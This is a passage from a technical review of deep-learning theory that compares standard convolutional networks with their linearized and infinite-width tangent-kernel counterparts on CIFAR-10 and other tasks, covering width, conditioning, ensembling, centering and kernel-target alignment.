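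*Feature learning and random features in standard finite-width convolutional neural networks* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2022), a later version of the study, adds modified versions of MNIST and reaches similar conclusions. It describes the wide standard networks as only slightly better than those of ordinary width, which fits the 2020 results for MNIST and the snakes better than those for CIFAR-10, where the gain was 16 points. It also reports a case in which a wide linearized network beats a standard network of ordinary width. The same happened on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 results, where the linearized LeNet at ×60 reached 65.6% and the original standard LeNet 62.5%, though the linearized network had more than 3,000 times as many weights.

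### Training accuracy and the train–test gap

The linearized networks of ordinary width fitted their training data poorly. The linearized LeNet's training accuracy on MNIST (92.9%) was within a point of its test accuracy, and the two were similarly close on CIFAR-10. The linearized AlexNet's accuracy on the snakes was 54.7% for training photographs and 35.2% for test photographs, a gap of almost 20 points. With only 13,000 training photographs, even a model that fits badly can pick up patterns that do not carry over to new photographs.

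Increasing the width raised both the training and test accuracy of the linearized LeNet. Its training accuracy nearly matched the standard network's on MNIST but was still much lower on CIFAR-10 at ×60. The linearized AlexNet's training accuracy stayed very low at every width, although the ×4 network had nearly a billion weights to fit 130,000 targets. Having more weights than targets is therefore not enough to fit the training data, because many of the fixed features are nearly redundant.

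The standard LeNet's train–test gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the network widened, even though the ×60 network had thousands of times more weights. The gap was about 30 points at the original width and at most 21.2 points at ×60, where test accuracy was 78.8%. The network's lead over its linearization still narrowed, because the linearized network's accuracy rose faster with width.

### Similar accuracy without similar outputs

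Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still give different answers on individual images, so Samarin and colleagues also compared LeNet with its linearization on single MNIST images that neither had trained on. They started both from the same weights, trained them on the same batches in the same order, and tracked each one's score for the correct digit. At the original width the two curves separated immediately. They became more alike as the width grew but were still clearly different at ×3 and ×5.

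*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested how well the kernel approximates a small trained regression network with three layers of width 128. Making the network ten times wider did not significantly improve the approximation.

### Widened VGG-11 and ResNet-18

The largest gaps come from stronger architectures. Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, at ×8 width and ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, at ×7 width on CIFAR-10. (The comparison table in the 2020 LeNet study lists these widths as ×6 and ×8.) They obtained the linearized versions by setting the output scale to $\alpha=10^7$, which keeps training deep in the lazy regime.

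| Network, CIFAR-10 | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Train–test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 ×8, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 | 10.2 |
| VGG-11 ×8, linearized | 61.0 | 61.7 | −0.7 |
| ResNet-18 ×7, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 | 8.4 |
| ResNet-18 ×7, linearized | 55.0 | 56.7 | −1.7 |

The linearization gaps are 28.0 and 34.3 points. As with the original LeNet, they come from differences in training accuracy. The standard VGG-11 led by 39 points on the training set, but its larger train–test gap reduced that lead by 11 points.

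ResNet-18 is more accurate than the other network under standard training but less accurate when linearized. The advantage of residual networks on this task does not seem to carry over to their features at the random starting weights. Chizat and colleagues also noted that, as the networks became lazy, they were no more accurate than some classical linear methods.

These gaps are larger than AlexNet's, even though Chizat and colleagues widened their networks more and CIFAR-10 should be an easier dataset than the snakes. Samarin and colleagues suggested that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison, or that VGG-11 and ResNet-18 learn features much more efficiently than AlexNet. AlexNet's gap may also be smaller partly because it reached only 57% on its small training set, which limited how far it could lead its linearized version. Without results for VGG-11 and ResNet-18 at their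 original widths, it is unclear whether their gaps were shrinking, but they were still very large at seven or eight times the usual width.

### What happens at infinite width

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network directly, but its tangent kernel has an exact formula. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for the tangent kernels of convolutional networks and ran it on all of CIFAR-10. The result shows the accuracy that the linearized network approaches as width grows, but the algorithm takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of positions in every pair of images.

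Arora and colleagues compared each kernel with a trained network of 1,024 channels per layer. They used two kinds of network. A flattened network gives every position in the image its own weights in the final layer. A pooled network averages each channel over the whole image before the final layer, so that layer does not depend on where in the image a pattern appeared. They trained the networks with squared loss and without weight decay, data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) or batch normalization (rescaling of activations within each batch). They averaged the network accuracies over three trials.

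| Layers | Flattened network (%) | Its infinite-width kernel (%) | Network's lead | Pooled network (%) | Its infinite-width kernel (%) | Network's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | −4.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 | −6.7 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | −5.3 | 80.9 | 75.9 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | −1.9 | 83.8 | 76.7 | 7.0 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 3.6 | 82.9 | 77.4 | 5.5 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 11.5 | 83.3 | 77.1 | 6.2 |

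At three layers, the kernel is more accurate than the trained network for both the pooled and flattened architectures, and it stays ahead up to six layers for the flattened one. The three-layer flattened network never fully fitted its training data, which may have lowered its accuracy. Deeper networks outperform their kernels, and the flattened network gained almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers while its kernel stayed between 64% and 66%. Later comparisons tend to quote only the 21-layer networks, where the flattened network's lead is largest. Arora and colleagues put the overall difference at 5 to 6 points, which is about right for pooled networks of four layers or more.

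This table compares a finite-width network with an infinite-width kernel, so the network's lead is not exactly a linearization gap. The linearization of the same finite network would usually do worse than the infinite-width kernel. Arora and colleagues found that kernels built from the gradients of randomly initialized 128-channel networks could be about 5 points less accurate than the exact kernel on the easy task of telling aeroplanes from cars.

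Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared all of these models on CIFAR-10. (This is separate from the 2019 paper by Lee and colleagues on wide networks evolving as linear models.) They used three-layer fully connected networks of width 2,048 and eight-layer convolutional networks with 512 channels. Basic training used a small constant learning rate, no weight decay and enough steps to fit the training data. Tuned training added weight decay, larger learning rates and optional early stopping. The numbers below are for the NTK parametrization, with the linearized accuracies rounded to whole points.

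| Network | Linearized (%) | Standard, basic training (%) | Standard, tuned training (%) | Infinite-width kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49 | 46.2 | 55.4 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 56 | 60.7 | 77.5 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooled | about 70 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 77.0 |

The last column gives the accuracy that the linearized network and the network with basic training should both approach as the width grows. For the fully connected network, both have to rise by about 10 points to reach it, and the linearized version was already slightly ahead. For the flattened network, they have to rise by about 11 and 6 points, respectively. For the pooled network, the linearized version has to rise by about 7 points, while the one with basic training has to fall by 3 to 4 points.

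A linearization gap can close while both networks improve, or partly because the standard network becomes less accurate. Which happens depends on the infinite-width kernel's accuracy. That accuracy also explains how kernels can look both good and bad in the same study. The infinite-width kernels beat the standard fully connected and flattened networks with basic training, but lost to the pooled ones.

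Tuned training need not bring even a very wide network to its kernel's accuracy, because weight decay toward zero and large learning rates break the equivalence between the two. Tuning raised the flattened network's accuracy by almost 17 points, from well below its kernel's to well above it. The fully connected network stayed behind its kernel even when tuned.

### The best kernels as of 2020

Better preprocessing removed part of the accuracy difference between networks and infinite-width kernels. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues applied regularized whitening, which reduces the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels. This raised the accuracy of the kernel for the pooled architecture from 77.0% to 83.2%. Networks of the same architecture with basic training reached between 83.8% and 84.9% on whitened images, 0.6 to 1.7 points above the kernel.

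Adding data augmentation raised the tangent kernel's accuracy only slightly further, to 83.7%. The corresponding networks, with augmentation and tuned training, reached 86.5% to 86.7%. Augmentation is hard to use with kernels because the computation a kernel requires grows with the square of the number of images. Computing the pooled kernel for CIFAR-10 without augmentation already took about 1,200 GPU-hours. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues therefore computed separate kernels for 32 altered copies of the training set and averaged their predictions.

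Other kernels often outperformed the tangent kernel. A related kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network with only its last layer trained, reached 84.8% under the same procedure. The highest accuracy in the comparison, 89.8%, came from a kernel that does not correspond to any finite-width network and that its designers had partly tuned on the test images.

These results address whether kernels can compete with networks, which is a separate question from whether a network matches its own linearization. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran left other kernels out of their comparisons for this reason. The 89.8% accuracy of a kernel not derived from a network does not show what a linearized VGG-11 can do. The whitening result is more relevant because it applies to the tangent kernel itself, but whitening also changes the input to both models.

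### Standard networks that get worse with width

If the infinite-width kernel is less accurate than a network of ordinary width, the network's accuracy must eventually fall as its width grows. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran designed experiments in which this fall could occur at widths they could train. They trained a standard network, its empirical kernel and its infinite-width kernel with the NTK parametrization, the same optimizer settings and a learning rate below the critical value, so all three must agree in the infinite-width limit. Each network was wide enough to fit its training data completely.

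In the first sweep, a small convolutional network learned to tell dogs from horses using 4,000 images from CIFAR-5m, at widths from 16 to 1,024 channels. In the second, a five-layer convolutional network learned whether a photographed house number was odd or even from 1,000 examples, at widths up to 4,096. In both sweeps, the empirical kernel's error fell toward the infinite-width kernel's error as width grew. The standard network's error fell at first, then rose toward the infinite-width kernel's error from below.

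The decline was stronger in the second sweep, as the theory suggests. The bound on the relative change in the kernel is roughly $\sqrt{n/h}$. At the largest width this is $\sqrt{4000/1024}\approx 2$ for the first sweep and $\sqrt{1000/4096}\approx 0.5$ for the second, so the second network was much closer to its limit. If the downturn depended only on the ratio of examples to width, a network trained on 50,000 images would need about 200,000 channels per layer to get as close to its limit. Given this rough estimate, it is not surprising that the widened LeNets kept improving. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran warn that the width at which a network starts to get worse may be too large to observe in practice.

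They also warn against relying too much on a single accuracy comparison, because which model is more accurate can depend on the size of the training set or the optimizer settings. This applies to their own sweeps, which use small training sets and two-class tasks. The sweeps are still convincing because the accuracies of both models moved toward the one value that they must share in theory.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tested a broader range of architectures on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose steadily with width for fully connected and pooled convolutional networks in both the standard and the NTK parametrization, and for flattened convolutional networks in the standard one. But flattened convolutional networks in the NTK parametrization were most accurate at an intermediate width.

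This exception differs from double descent, in which test accuracy drops sharply when a model has just enough weights to fit the training data and then recovers as the model grows. All the widths in the sweep were well beyond that point.

With basic training under the NTK parametrization, the pooled network was already more accurate than its infinite-width kernel, so its accuracy cannot keep rising with width and must eventually fall. The sweep probably ended too early to show this. The argument doesn't apply to the versions trained with weight decay or a large learning rate.

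### Why an intermediate width can be best

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues conjecture that a flattened convolutional network loses any benefit from translation equivariance as it widens and approaches its kernel. Translation equivariance means that when an image shifts, the activations shift with it, because a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere. A network can use this property to recognize a pattern in a position where it never saw it during training. But at infinite width, equivariance provably has no effect on a flattened network's output, and the kernel would be the same if every position had its own filters.

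Shifting and cropping the test images lowered the accuracy of a wide flattened network as fast as that of a fully connected network, which has no filters to share. A flattened network with 128 channels and some weight decay lost accuracy much more slowly. Pooled networks were the most robust, as expected, because averaging over positions makes them nearly insensitive to shifts at any width.

The conjecture also fits the depth results of Arora and colleagues, in which extra layers greatly improved flattened networks but not their kernels. However, the shifting experiment changed both the width and the weight decay, so it does not show that width alone is responsible.

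Weight decay may also help explain why the intermediate optimum appeared only under the NTK parametrization. The same penalty has a different effect there because, when expressed in a standard network's weights, the NTK version multiplies each layer's penalty by the width of the layer before it. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that weight decay helped networks in the NTK parametrization by up to 6 points more than standard ones, and that flattened networks of moderate width benefited most. Standard networks also improved when given the rescaled penalty.

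Geiger and colleagues give a more general account that separates two effects of width. When they held $\alpha\sqrt h$ fixed to keep the training regime the same, the test error of single networks fell as width grew, but the error of the average of 20 networks with different random starts hardly changed. In that setting, width helped only by making the result depend less on the random start.

When $\alpha$ stays fixed instead, as it usually does, widening the network also moves training toward the lazy regime. Geiger and colleagues use this to explain a result from their earlier experiments, in which the averaged network had its lowest test error at a finite width, beyond which the error rose again. That width was larger than the smallest one able to fit the training data. Averaging makes the rise visible because it removes most of the benefit that a single network gets from becoming less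 random as it widens. A single network can keep improving for a while after its features start to do worse, as long as the reduction in randomness helps more.

This account predicts that accuracy will change when the regime changes, but not that it will always fall. The fully connected networks of Geiger and colleagues, for example, mostly did better in the lazy regime.

A network's accuracy can also approach that of its linearized model when the width stays fixed. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 100-dimensional inputs, with targets generated by a three-neuron network. As they increased the variance of the starting weights, which makes training lazier, the network generalized worse until its performance levelled off at that of the linearized model.

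### Infinite width with and without feature learning

These downturns depend on the parametrization as well as the width. Under the maximal update parametrization (µP), an infinitely wide network still learns features, so its accuracy need not fall to that of a fixed kernel.

Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, compared finite networks with infinitely wide ones that either act as a fixed kernel or learn features. In both cases, a wide network's error was close to that of its infinite-width counterpart when the training set was small. Beyond a critical number of training examples, the finite network did worse.

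This result can be consistent with Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran's finding that a finite network was better than the infinite one, because the comparisons differ. Their networks learned features at finite width but not at infinite width, so the finite networks' advantage over the kernel came from feature learning. An infinitely wide network in the feature-learning regime keeps that advantage and also avoids the random variation of a finite one.

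## How much of the gap comes from poor fitting and random variation

Some of the linearization gap may arise because the linearized network fits its training labels badly, or because its predictions depend heavily on the random starting weights. Both problems have remedies that leave the features fixed, such as solving the linear model exactly or averaging many networks. If a remedy closes part of the gap, that part did not come from feature learning.

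### Too few independent features

Training a linearized network on squared loss amounts to solving a linear system $Au=y$, where $u=w-w_0$ is the change in the weights from their starting values. Each row of $A$ is the gradient of one output on one training example, and $y$ lists the targets minus the starting outputs. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, $A$ has 500,000 rows but only about 60,000 columns at the original width, so most possible targets have no exact solution. The network still has only about 240,000 weights at ×2, and the weights outnumber the targets only from about ×3.

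Wider linearized networks still fitted CIFAR-10 and the snake photographs poorly, and Samarin and colleagues suspected that the rows of $A$ were nearly redundant. They checked this with the effective rank, a measure that Roy and Vetterli introduced in 2007. The singular values $\sigma_k$ of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of its independent directions. Dividing each one by their sum gives the shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is

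$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

If $r$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is $r$. If a matrix has singular values 1, 1, 0.01 and 0.01, its ordinary rank is 4 but its effective rank is about 2.1, because the two small singular values add little to it.

Samarin and colleagues computed the effective rank for 600 examples, which give 6,000 rows, using MNIST digits for LeNet and snake photographs for AlexNet. The effective rank was well below 6,000 at every width for both networks, and for LeNet it clearly rose with width. The 600 examples are a small part of either training set, however. An exact solution can still exist when the effective rank is low, but it involves directions with tiny singular values, which gradient descent fits very slowly. Once a network has more weights than targets, a poor fit is therefore mostly due to limited training time.

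### Why pooling slows the linearized network

A linearized network takes longest to fit the part of the labels that lies along the kernel matrix's eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. With a learning rate of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, the error in that part falls to about $e^{-t/\kappa}$ of its initial value after $t$ steps, where $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the condition number. Reducing it to 1% takes about $4.6\,\kappa$ steps.

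*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz, 2019) calculates the condition number for very wide and very deep networks. In one case, the starting weights are at a critical scale, where similar inputs neither merge nor drift apart exponentially fast as they pass through the layers. For a convolutional network, the calculation begins with a kernel that compares a position in one image with a position in another. At great depth, and up to a common factor, this kernel is 1 when both the images and the positions match, and 1/3 otherwise.

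The last layer then combines the positions. Suppose there are $n$ training images with $d$ positions each. A flattened network compares only matching positions, so the kernel is 1 for an image with itself and 1/3 for two different images. A pooled network averages over all $d^2$ pairs of positions. The kernel for two different images is still 1/3, but when an image is compared with itself, only $d$ of the pairs contribute a 1.

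| | Image with itself | Two different images | Largest eigenvalue | Other eigenvalues | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | $1$ | $1/3$ | $(n+2)/3$ | $2/3$ | $(n+2)/2$ |
| Pooled | $1/3+2/(3d)$ | $1/3$ | $n/3+2/(3d)$ | $2/(3d)$ | $(dn+2)/2$ |

Pooling therefore raises the condition number by a factor of about $d$. It averages away most of the differences between images, so the linearized network can only use the small differences that remain to distinguish them. The kernels that Xiao and colleagues computed for small batches of 6×6 images approached both condition numbers as depth increased.

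CIFAR-10 images have 32×32 = 1,024 pixels, so pooling should slow the linearized network's training by a factor of about 1,000. With 45,000 training images, the formula gives a condition number of about 23 million, and reducing the slowest-shrinking part of the error to 1% of its initial value would take around 100 million steps. This estimate is rough because the eigenvalues of a real eight-layer network are more spread out than in this limit.

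In their comparison of finite and infinite networks, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues trained the linearized pooled network for more than 10 million steps with various learning rates and strengths of weight decay. Its best training accuracy was still below 90%, and its test accuracy was about 70%. The exact infinite-width kernel, which needs no gradient descent, was about 7 points more accurate. The standard network was 10.6 points more accurate than the linearized one, so about 7 points of that gap disappear when the infinite-width kernel replaces the linearized network. Slow training probably explains much of this 7-point difference, but finite width also affects it.

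Better conditioning would not necessarily give better predictions. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021) proves that pooling over a window of $w$ positions improves data efficiency by a factor of $w$ but does not improve training efficiency when data are unlimited. This fits the results above, where the pooled kernel is the most accurate of the three and the linearized pooled network is the hardest to train. Xiao and colleagues also studied deep networks whose starting weights were so large that similar inputs became unrelated after many layers. The kernel was almost perfectly conditioned, and the networks fitted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly, but their test accuracy was around 10%, the same as guessing.

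### Numerical precision

A badly conditioned kernel is also sensitive to rounding. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues modelled rounding as random noise on every entry of the kernel matrix. For 50,000 images, this noise can shift eigenvalues by about $4\times10^{-5}$ in single precision (about seven significant digits) and $7\times10^{-14}$ in double precision. For the pooled kernel, the smallest eigenvalues fall below the single-precision noise at around 10,000 images, fewer than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. In double precision, under this model, they stay above the noise until about 10 billion images.

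Adding a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix masks the single-precision noise, but it also discards some of the information in the directions with small eigenvalues. Arora and colleagues added $5\times10^{-5}$, about the size of that noise, in their kernel experiments.

Higher precision does not remove every instability in pooled networks. Andreassen and Dyer (2020), in *Asymptotics of Wide Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained an ordinary pooled network on 20 handwritten digits and saw large spikes in the loss late in training. Double precision delayed the spikes only slightly. A smaller learning rate or a wider network also delayed them.

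### Variation between random starts

Two networks that differ only in their random starting weights make different predictions after training on the same data. Let $\bar f(x)$ be the average prediction over all random starts, and let $\delta(x)$ be the deviation of a single network from it. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar f+\delta-y)^2\big]=(\bar f-y)^2+\mathbb E[\delta^2].$$

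The cross term disappears because $\delta$ averages to zero. The first term is the squared bias, which is the same for every random start, and the second is the variance. A finer split also separates the variance due to the choice of training set. In experiments by Atanasov and colleagues, most of the variance came from the starting weights.

An ensemble averages the outputs of several independently trained networks. With $M$ networks, the bias stays the same and the variance falls to $\mathbb E[\delta^2]/M$. Suppose the target is 1 and the predictions of single networks have a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected squared error of one network is $0.04+0.09=0.13$. For an ensemble of 20, it is $0.04+0.0045=0.0445$, about 90% of which comes from bias.

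Increasing the width also reduces the variance. The kernel at random initialization differs from its infinite-width limit by order $1/\sqrt h$. This causes deviations of the same order in the predictions, and so a variance of order $1/h$. Geiger and colleagues measured a $1/h$ decay in both lazy networks and networks that learn features. If the network in the example has width 100, one network of width 2,000 has the same variance as the ensemble of 20. But the ensemble has 20 × 100² = 200,000 weights per hidden layer, while the wide network has 4 million.

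Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) argue heuristically in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* that random variation affects accuracy in much the same way as squared error. A small deviation in a network's output shifts the boundary between two classes, and only images close to the boundary change their predicted label. Shifts in opposite directions cancel to first order, so the extra error grows with the square of the deviation. In their tests on classifying digits as even or odd, the excess error of an ensemble of $M$ networks fell as $1/M$. Averaging also removed most of the benefit of extra width, so they recommend using a fixed computing budget for several networks of moderate size instead of one large network.

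Part of the variation comes directly from the starting output $f(w_0,x)$. Training has to cancel this output on the training images, but the cancellation is imperfect on new images. Atanasov and colleagues point out that for a lazy network, the effect is equivalent to adding random noise to the training labels. Centering removes this noise by subtracting $f(w_0,x)$ from the network's output throughout training.

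### What centering and averaging do to the gap

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues tried both remedies on CIFAR-10, using 64 random starts for each ensemble. The table shows test accuracy in percent under the NTK parametrization.

| Network | Linearized, single | Linearized, centered | Linearized, ensemble | Standard, single | Standard, centered | Standard, ensemble | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
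| Fully connected | 48.6 | 52.1 | 58.0 | 46.2 | 51.7 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 55.8 | 58.9 | 65.5 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooled | about 70 | – | – | 80.6 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 77.0 |

Ensembling fully connected networks closes nearly all of their 12-point gap with the kernel. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues conclude that these networks do worse than their kernels mainly because of random variation.

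Among the pooled networks, by contrast, a single standard network already beat its kernel, and ensembling extends the lead to 8 points. Without whitening or data augmentation, the ensemble also beats the best kernel derived from the same architecture, which reached 84.8% with both. After averaging on the smaller two-class tasks of Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks likewise mostly did better in the lazy regime, while a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 did better when it learned features.

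Ensembling changes the linearization gap much less than it changes accuracy, because random variation lowers the accuracy of both the standard network and its linearization. The gap goes from −2.4 points to about zero for the fully connected network. For the flattened network, it goes from 4.9 to 5.8 points, although both models gain about 10 points. Variation between random starts therefore helps explain why a finite network falls short of an infinite-width kernel, but it is a much weaker explanation for why a standard network beats its own linearization.

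Centering gives a different result for the flattened network, reducing its gap from 4.9 points to −0.8. In the standard parametrization, the gap falls from 4.3 points to 0.2. The centered standard networks could even use learning rates above the critical value, which the linearized ones could not. The results may differ because an uncentered network has to move its weights further to cancel its starting output, which may change its features more.

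The two remedies can also be combined. For fully connected networks, centered ensembles reached a squared test error of 0.0302 with standard training and 0.0304 with linearized training, against 0.0305 for the kernel. For flattened networks, the corresponding errors were 0.0278, 0.0286 and 0.0283. So neither architecture shows much of a gap with basic training once both sources of noise are removed. For pooled networks, the standard ensemble reached 0.0157 and the kernel 0.0232, so the ensemble's error was about a third lower. That difference cannot come from random variation or slow training, because the ensemble removes most of the variation and the kernel is an exact solution.

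Atanasov and colleagues calculated that the predictions of an ensemble of finite linearized networks differ from those of the infinite-width kernel by order $1/h$, while those of a single network differ by order $1/\sqrt h$. In their experiments with lazy networks, averaging the kernels of several networks and then solving one regression worked better than averaging the networks' predictions. For networks that learned features strongly, the two methods performed almost equally well.

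### Tuning, early stopping and whitening

Hyperparameters that suit the standard network can put its linearization at a disadvantage, as they did for AlexNet. But tuning can also raise the standard network's accuracy by moving it away from the kernel regime. Most of the flattened network's gain from tuning came from combining weight decay with early stopping. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues found that the two together added 15 points, while weight decay alone added less than one.

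Early stopping has a close equivalent for kernels. Gradient descent for time $t$ fits a fraction $1-e^{-\eta\lambda t}$ of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Kernel ridge regression, which adds a constant $r$ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, fits a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+r)$. If $r=1/(\eta t)$, the two fractions are close:

| Eigenvalue | Fraction fitted with early stopping | Fraction fitted with ridge regression |
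|---|---|---|
| $10\,r$ | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| $r$ | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| $r/10$ | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Early stopping and ridge regularization both fit the directions with large eigenvalues and largely ignore those with small ones. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed this similarity on CIFAR-10 and found that in most cases, some early stopping and some ridge regularization gave the best validation accuracy. A linearized network that stops short of 100% training accuracy therefore does not necessarily lose test accuracy. The part of the labels it has not yet fitted may generalize worst, so a large difference in training accuracy can exaggerate how much poor fitting reduces test accuracy.

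They also tried penalizing a standard network's distance from its starting weights, the finite-network counterpart of ridge regularization. Accuracy stayed flat as they strengthened the penalty, until the network could no longer fit the data. Ordinary weight decay did improve accuracy.

Whitening rescales the pixel data so that every direction of variation has about the same size, without changing the training method. Full whitening lowered accuracy for both kernels and networks. Regularized whitening rescales the weakest directions less. With the right amount of regularization, the kernels gained 1.4 points for the fully connected architecture, 3.0 for the flattened one and 6.2 for the pooled one.

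Whitening brought the pooled kernel within 1 to 2 points of a single finite network, which suggests that image preprocessing caused much of its original deficit. But a single network's predictions still contain random variation, which the kernel's do not. Ensembling added 4.6 points to the pooled network on unwhitened images. If it added half as much on whitened ones, the kernel would again be several points behind the ensemble.

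### How many examples make the variation matter

More training data reduces the error of an infinitely wide network, but it does not remove the variance that comes from finite width. If the infinite-width error falls as $n^{-\beta}$ with $n$ training examples, and the variance is about $1/h$ at width $h$, the two are equal when $n$ is around $h^{1/\beta}$. Beyond that point, the finite network's error starts to level off while the infinite-width error keeps falling.

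Atanasov and colleagues tested this by training three-layer ReLU networks on ten-dimensional inputs, with a target that was a polynomial of a single direction in the input. They used widths from 30 to about 2,150 and between 30 and 10,000 examples. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random starts. They defined the onset of variance-limited behavior as the number of examples at which variation between random starts makes up half of the test error. Theory gives $\beta=2$ for this task, so the onset should grow as $\sqrt h$, and it roughly did.

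| Learning-curve exponent $\beta$ | Predicted onset at $h=1{,}000$, with unknown constants set to 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 32 examples |
| 1 | 1,000 examples |
| 0.5 | 1 million examples |

Atanasov and colleagues expect exponents below 2 on realistic tasks, which would put the onset later. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues are consistent with this. With 45,000 training images, ensembling removed about a third of the squared error for fully connected networks, about a quarter for flattened convolutional networks and about a fifth for pooled ones. None had reached the point where random variation makes up half the error, even though variation was already lowering the fully connected networks' accuracy by 12 points.

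Feature learning delays the point at which finite-width networks start to do worse than the infinite-width kernel. On the polynomial tasks, networks with a small output scale beat the kernel over an intermediate range of training-set sizes, but they too did worse with enough data. Atanasov and colleagues also trained wide residual networks to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, using between 512 and 32,768 images. The lazier networks had higher error at every training-set size. Ensembling 20 networks helped the lazy ones more, so some of their deficit came from random variation, but ensembles of networks that learned features still did best.

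### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of a network with its linearization should use the same architecture, starting weights and images for both, and should tune each model separately. If one is centered, the other should be too. Whitening the images for only one model would change the data as well as the model. Both should be averaged over the same number of random starts, since a single finite network's results depend on its random start and an infinite-width kernel's do not.

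The linear model also needs an exact solution, or at least a report of its training accuracy. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent on the weights of their linearized networks took a very long time, so they solved them another way. An exact solution is harder for CIFAR-10 because, with ten outputs and 50,000 images, the empirical kernel of a finite network has 500,000 rows and columns and takes up about 2 terabytes in double precision.

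The LeNet and AlexNet comparisons meet only some of these conditions, because Samarin and colleagues ran each network once, did not center the outputs and stopped after 100 passes through the data. Slow fitting could therefore explain some of LeNet ×60's 13-point lead over its linearization on CIFAR-10. Centering might also recover a few points, as it did for the flattened networks of Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues. The pooled networks are stronger evidence that learned features help, because they keep a large lead over an exactly solved kernel.

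## How the tangent kernel adapts to the task during training

The usual explanation for why pooled networks still outperform an exactly solved kernel is that gradient descent changes an ordinary network's kernel during training. A fixed kernel learns some functions much more easily than others, and on this account the changes make the function behind the labels one of the easy ones.

### What a fixed kernel learns easily

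A kernel breaks down into eigenfunctions, which do for all possible inputs what the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix do for the training set:

$$K(x,x')=\sum_j \lambda_j\,e_j(x)\,e_j(x').$$

The eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ set how fast gradient descent fits each part of the target, and they also affect how many examples the kernel needs. Let $g(x)$ be the target, equal to $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, and let $c_j=\mathbb E[e_j(x)g(x)]$ be its overlap with the $j$-th eigenfunction. The squared kernel norm of the target is

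$$\|g\|_K^2=\sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use a standard bound for kernel regression with a ridge penalty, which holds with high probability for $n$ training examples:

$$\text{test error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\|g\|_K^2\;\mathbb E[K(x,x)]}{n}}\right).$$

Suppose a kernel has one eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and another with eigenvalue 0.01. A target equal to the first has a squared norm of 1, and a target equal to the second has a squared norm of 100, so the second target needs 100 times as many examples to get the same bound.

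Multiplying the whole kernel by ten does not change the bound, because $\|g\|_K^2$ falls tenfold while $\mathbb E[K(x,x)]$ rises tenfold. A kernel that grows only in overall scale will fit the data faster at a given learning rate, but the bound gives no reason to expect better predictions. For the bound to improve, the eigenvalues along the target have to grow relative to the others.

The smallest eigenvalues are hard to estimate and have the largest effect on the norm, so researchers often measure kernel–target alignment instead:

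$$A(g)=\mathbb E[g(x)K(x,x')g(x')]=\sum_j\lambda_j c_j^2.$$

This is also the squared length of the average gradient weighted by the labels, $\mathbb E[g(x)\nabla f(w_0,x)]$. For a network whose output starts at zero, it is the rate at which the squared loss (with a factor of ½) initially falls. For targets of $\pm1$, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show that $\|g\|_K^2\ge 1/A(g)$, so a target with low alignment must have a large norm. A target with high alignment can also have a large norm. In the example above, a target with 90% of its weight on the first eigenfunction ($c_1^2=0.9$) and 10% on the second has an alignment of about 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. Its squared norm is $0.9+0.1/0.01=10.9$, almost ten times the lower bound.

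The eigenfunctions of the initial kernel also help predict which labels are hard for ordinary networks to learn. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 images with the sign of one eigenfunction at a time. Both the standard networks and their linearizations were less accurate on labels from eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. A ResNet-18 also took more steps to fit these labels, and its weights moved further.

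### How training turns the kernel toward the labels

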